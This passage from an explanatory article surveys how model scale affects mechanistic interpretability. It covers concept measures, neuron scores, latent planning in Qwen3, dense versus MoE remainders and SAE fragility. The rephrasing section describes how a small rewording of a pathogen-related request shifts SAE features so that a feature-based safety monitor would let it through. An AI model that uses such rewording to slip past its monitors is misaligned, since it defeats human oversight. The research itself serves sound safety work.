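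The 87.6 percent includes unlabelled concepts. For example, if labelled concepts contributed 1 unit, unlabelled concepts 6 and the residual 1, the measure would be 87.5 percent, but labelled concepts would make up only an eighth of the total.

The concepts also describe only the model's last step. The list of concepts stays the same length as the model grows, so the share of parameters that handle them falls from about 89 percent in a model with 10 million parameters to 4 percent in Steerling-8B. The other 96 percent are mostly in an ordinary dense transformer, which determines which concepts apply. All four measures can therefore improve while covering a smaller share of the model.

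Training also affected these measures. At equal compute, larger models kept labelled and unlabelled concepts more separate, whereas models trained on more text matched labels to words better. The two kinds of concept began to overlap much more in the last third of Steerling-8B's main training run. The researchers attribute this to the training schedule, but their smaller trial runs had shown no sign of it.

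### Earlier scores

Earlier studies were less encouraging. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced a widely used score. According to *Self-Ablating Transformers*, one language model writes a description of a neuron, then uses it to predict the neuron's activations on new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI found that the method worked less well on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. A low score could be due to an unclear neuron or a weak explainer model, and better explainers did raise the scores.

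Zimmermann and colleagues tested interpretability with human participants in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Participants saw example images for a unit and then chose which of two new images would activate it. Across nine image models, neither larger models nor larger training sets made the task easier. None of the newer models beat GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which contradicts the idea that models keep getting easier to interpret as they classify better.

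Adding width alone has had more consistent effects. Gao and colleagues found that it made their weight-sparse models both more capable and easier to interpret. In the dense story models of Korznikov and colleagues, the average score for neurons rose slightly with width.

### Mechanisms that small models lack

Researchers often study small models in the hope that larger ones work the same way, but some mechanisms appear only above a certain size. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They say a model plans when it represents a word before writing it and that representation also influences the words leading up to it.

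The main test uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and the model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it. The two smallest models always chose "a", and the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were in between.

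Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to trace the cause. In the largest model, features for "accountant" activate other features that promote "an". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying their activations by five made "an" much more likely. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so those models seem to have an early form of the same mechanism. When they failed, far fewer of these features were active. In the two smallest models, the features were rarely active.

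The smaller models can fail even when they can work out the answer. In a similar test, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Even a complete explanation of the smallest model would therefore reveal little about how the largest one plans. The same difficulty recurs at larger sizes. Even the larger Qwen3 models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets, although Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the rhyming word "rabbit" in advance and wrote a line that led up to it. As a result, Gao and colleagues' proposed catalogue of circuits in small sparse models could help researchers recognize mechanisms that small and large models share, but not those that only large models have.

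### Clarity, share and remainder

Much of the disagreement about size comes from treating three quantities as one. The clarity of a typical part is how well a description fits one neuron, feature or expert. The explained share is the fraction of the whole computation that has a correct explanation. The unexplained remainder is the amount that has none:

remainder = total size × (1 − explained share)

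Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. That could happen even if every part of a model became easier to interpret.

An invented example shows how expert sparsity might affect the three quantities. Suppose a dense model has 10 billion parameters, and researchers have explained 60 percent of them. An MoE with the same compute per token has 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active. Its parts are clearer, so researchers have explained 80 percent.

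| | Dense model | MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion |
| Parameters used on one token | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Explained share | 60% | 80% |
| Unexplained in the whole model | 4 billion | 20 billion |
| Unexplained on one token | 4 billion | 2 billion |

The MoE is better for finding out why a model produced a particular word, because half as much of the computation behind that word is unexplained as in the dense model. It is worse for showing that a model will never do a certain thing, which was Elhage and colleagues' purpose, because 20 billion of its parameters remain unexplained, compared with 4 billion in the dense model. To get down to 4 billion, researchers would have to explain 96 percent of the MoE, or 98.5 percent if it had 27 times as many parameters as it used on each token, like Kimi K3.

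The figure for one token is right only if the active parameters are as well explained as the rest, and they may not be. Suppose that 4 billion of the MoE's parameters, including those for attention, run on every token and that nobody has explained any of them. The other 16 billion unexplained parameters are then among the 96 billion in the experts. If 6 billion expert parameters run on each token, about 1 billion of those are unexplained. The total for one token is then 5 billion, more than in the dense model. This concern is realistic because more than half of the parameters that K3 uses on a token run on every token.

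Explaining some parameters also accounts for more of a model's behavior than explaining others. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, Dravid and colleagues switched off 2,672 neurons that matched neurons in GPT-2, about 7 percent of the model's neurons. This harmed its predictions far more than switching off the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers. Explaining a small set of important neurons could therefore account for much of what a model does on ordinary text. But researchers usually explain the easiest parts first, so the last 20 percent of a model may take more work to explain than the first 80 percent.

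Experts may also repeat one another. If several have learned to handle commas in the same way, one explanation covers them all. Load balancing may increase this repetition by spreading text on one subject over many experts. Repetition alone would cancel the MoE's disadvantage in the example only if each unexplained piece occurred five times on average, so that 20 billion parameters contained only 4 billion parameters' worth of different material. But repetition is more likely in common skills than in rare facts, and researchers probably explain common skills first.

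Finally, the efficiency of automated tools may improve faster than models grow. If models grew tenfold while the compute needed to explain each parameter fell twentyfold, explaining a whole model would take half as much compute. In the search for matched neurons, compute rose 48-fold while the models grew about 300-fold, from about 4 GPU-hours for a pair with around 100 million parameters to 192 for a pair with around 30 billion. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of neurons, though, so compute may rise faster at larger sizes. Finding a match also doesn't explain what a neuron does.

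Explanations that are easy to produce help only if researchers can tell which ones are right. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined 1,001 stored tests in which a language model had used a description to judge when a feature of GPT-2 was active. A simple rule that ignored the description did better than the published score in 735 tests and worse in 89. A high score in such a test may therefore be weak evidence that the description is right.

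### Whether explanations survive rephrasing

The example also assumes that if an explanation is right for one text, it is right for similar texts. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this for SAEs and transcoders on five models with up to about 2 billion parameters. They rephrased sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after, using the overlap measure that Wang and colleagues used for lists of experts.

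Replacing a single word with a synonym reduced the average overlap for GPT-2's SAE to 0.37, so about 11 of the 20 features remained. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to 0.13, or about five features. In one example, a sentence about cultivating a pathogen activated features for that subject, but after a small change the strongest features concerned workplace culture. A safety monitor that relied on those features would have let the request through. Some of the change comes from the model itself rather than the SAE, since the one-word replacements changed the model's predicted next token 21 percent of the time.

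Ladner and Althoff then used formal verification to prove how far an explanation can be from the model. For a transcoder T that replaces a feed-forward layer F, they look for the smallest δ they can prove such that

largest entry of |F(h) − T(h)| ≤ δ

for every hidden state h in a region that covers the rephrased sentences. In GPT-2, the proven limits were larger in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger errors there, so the increase is not just a weakness of the proofs. Retraining the SAE for one layer with verification in mind reduced its limit by about 90 percent, but the researchers could still guarantee that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would remain.

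These results don't prove that large models are impossible to interpret. The five models had different SAEs and transcoders, so comparing them doesn't show a trend with size. The problem also concerns networks that stand in for a model, rather than neurons that researchers read directly. But the guarantees are hard to extend to larger systems. Even for models this small, the method checks one layer at a time and cannot yet track a set of rephrased sentences through the whole network.
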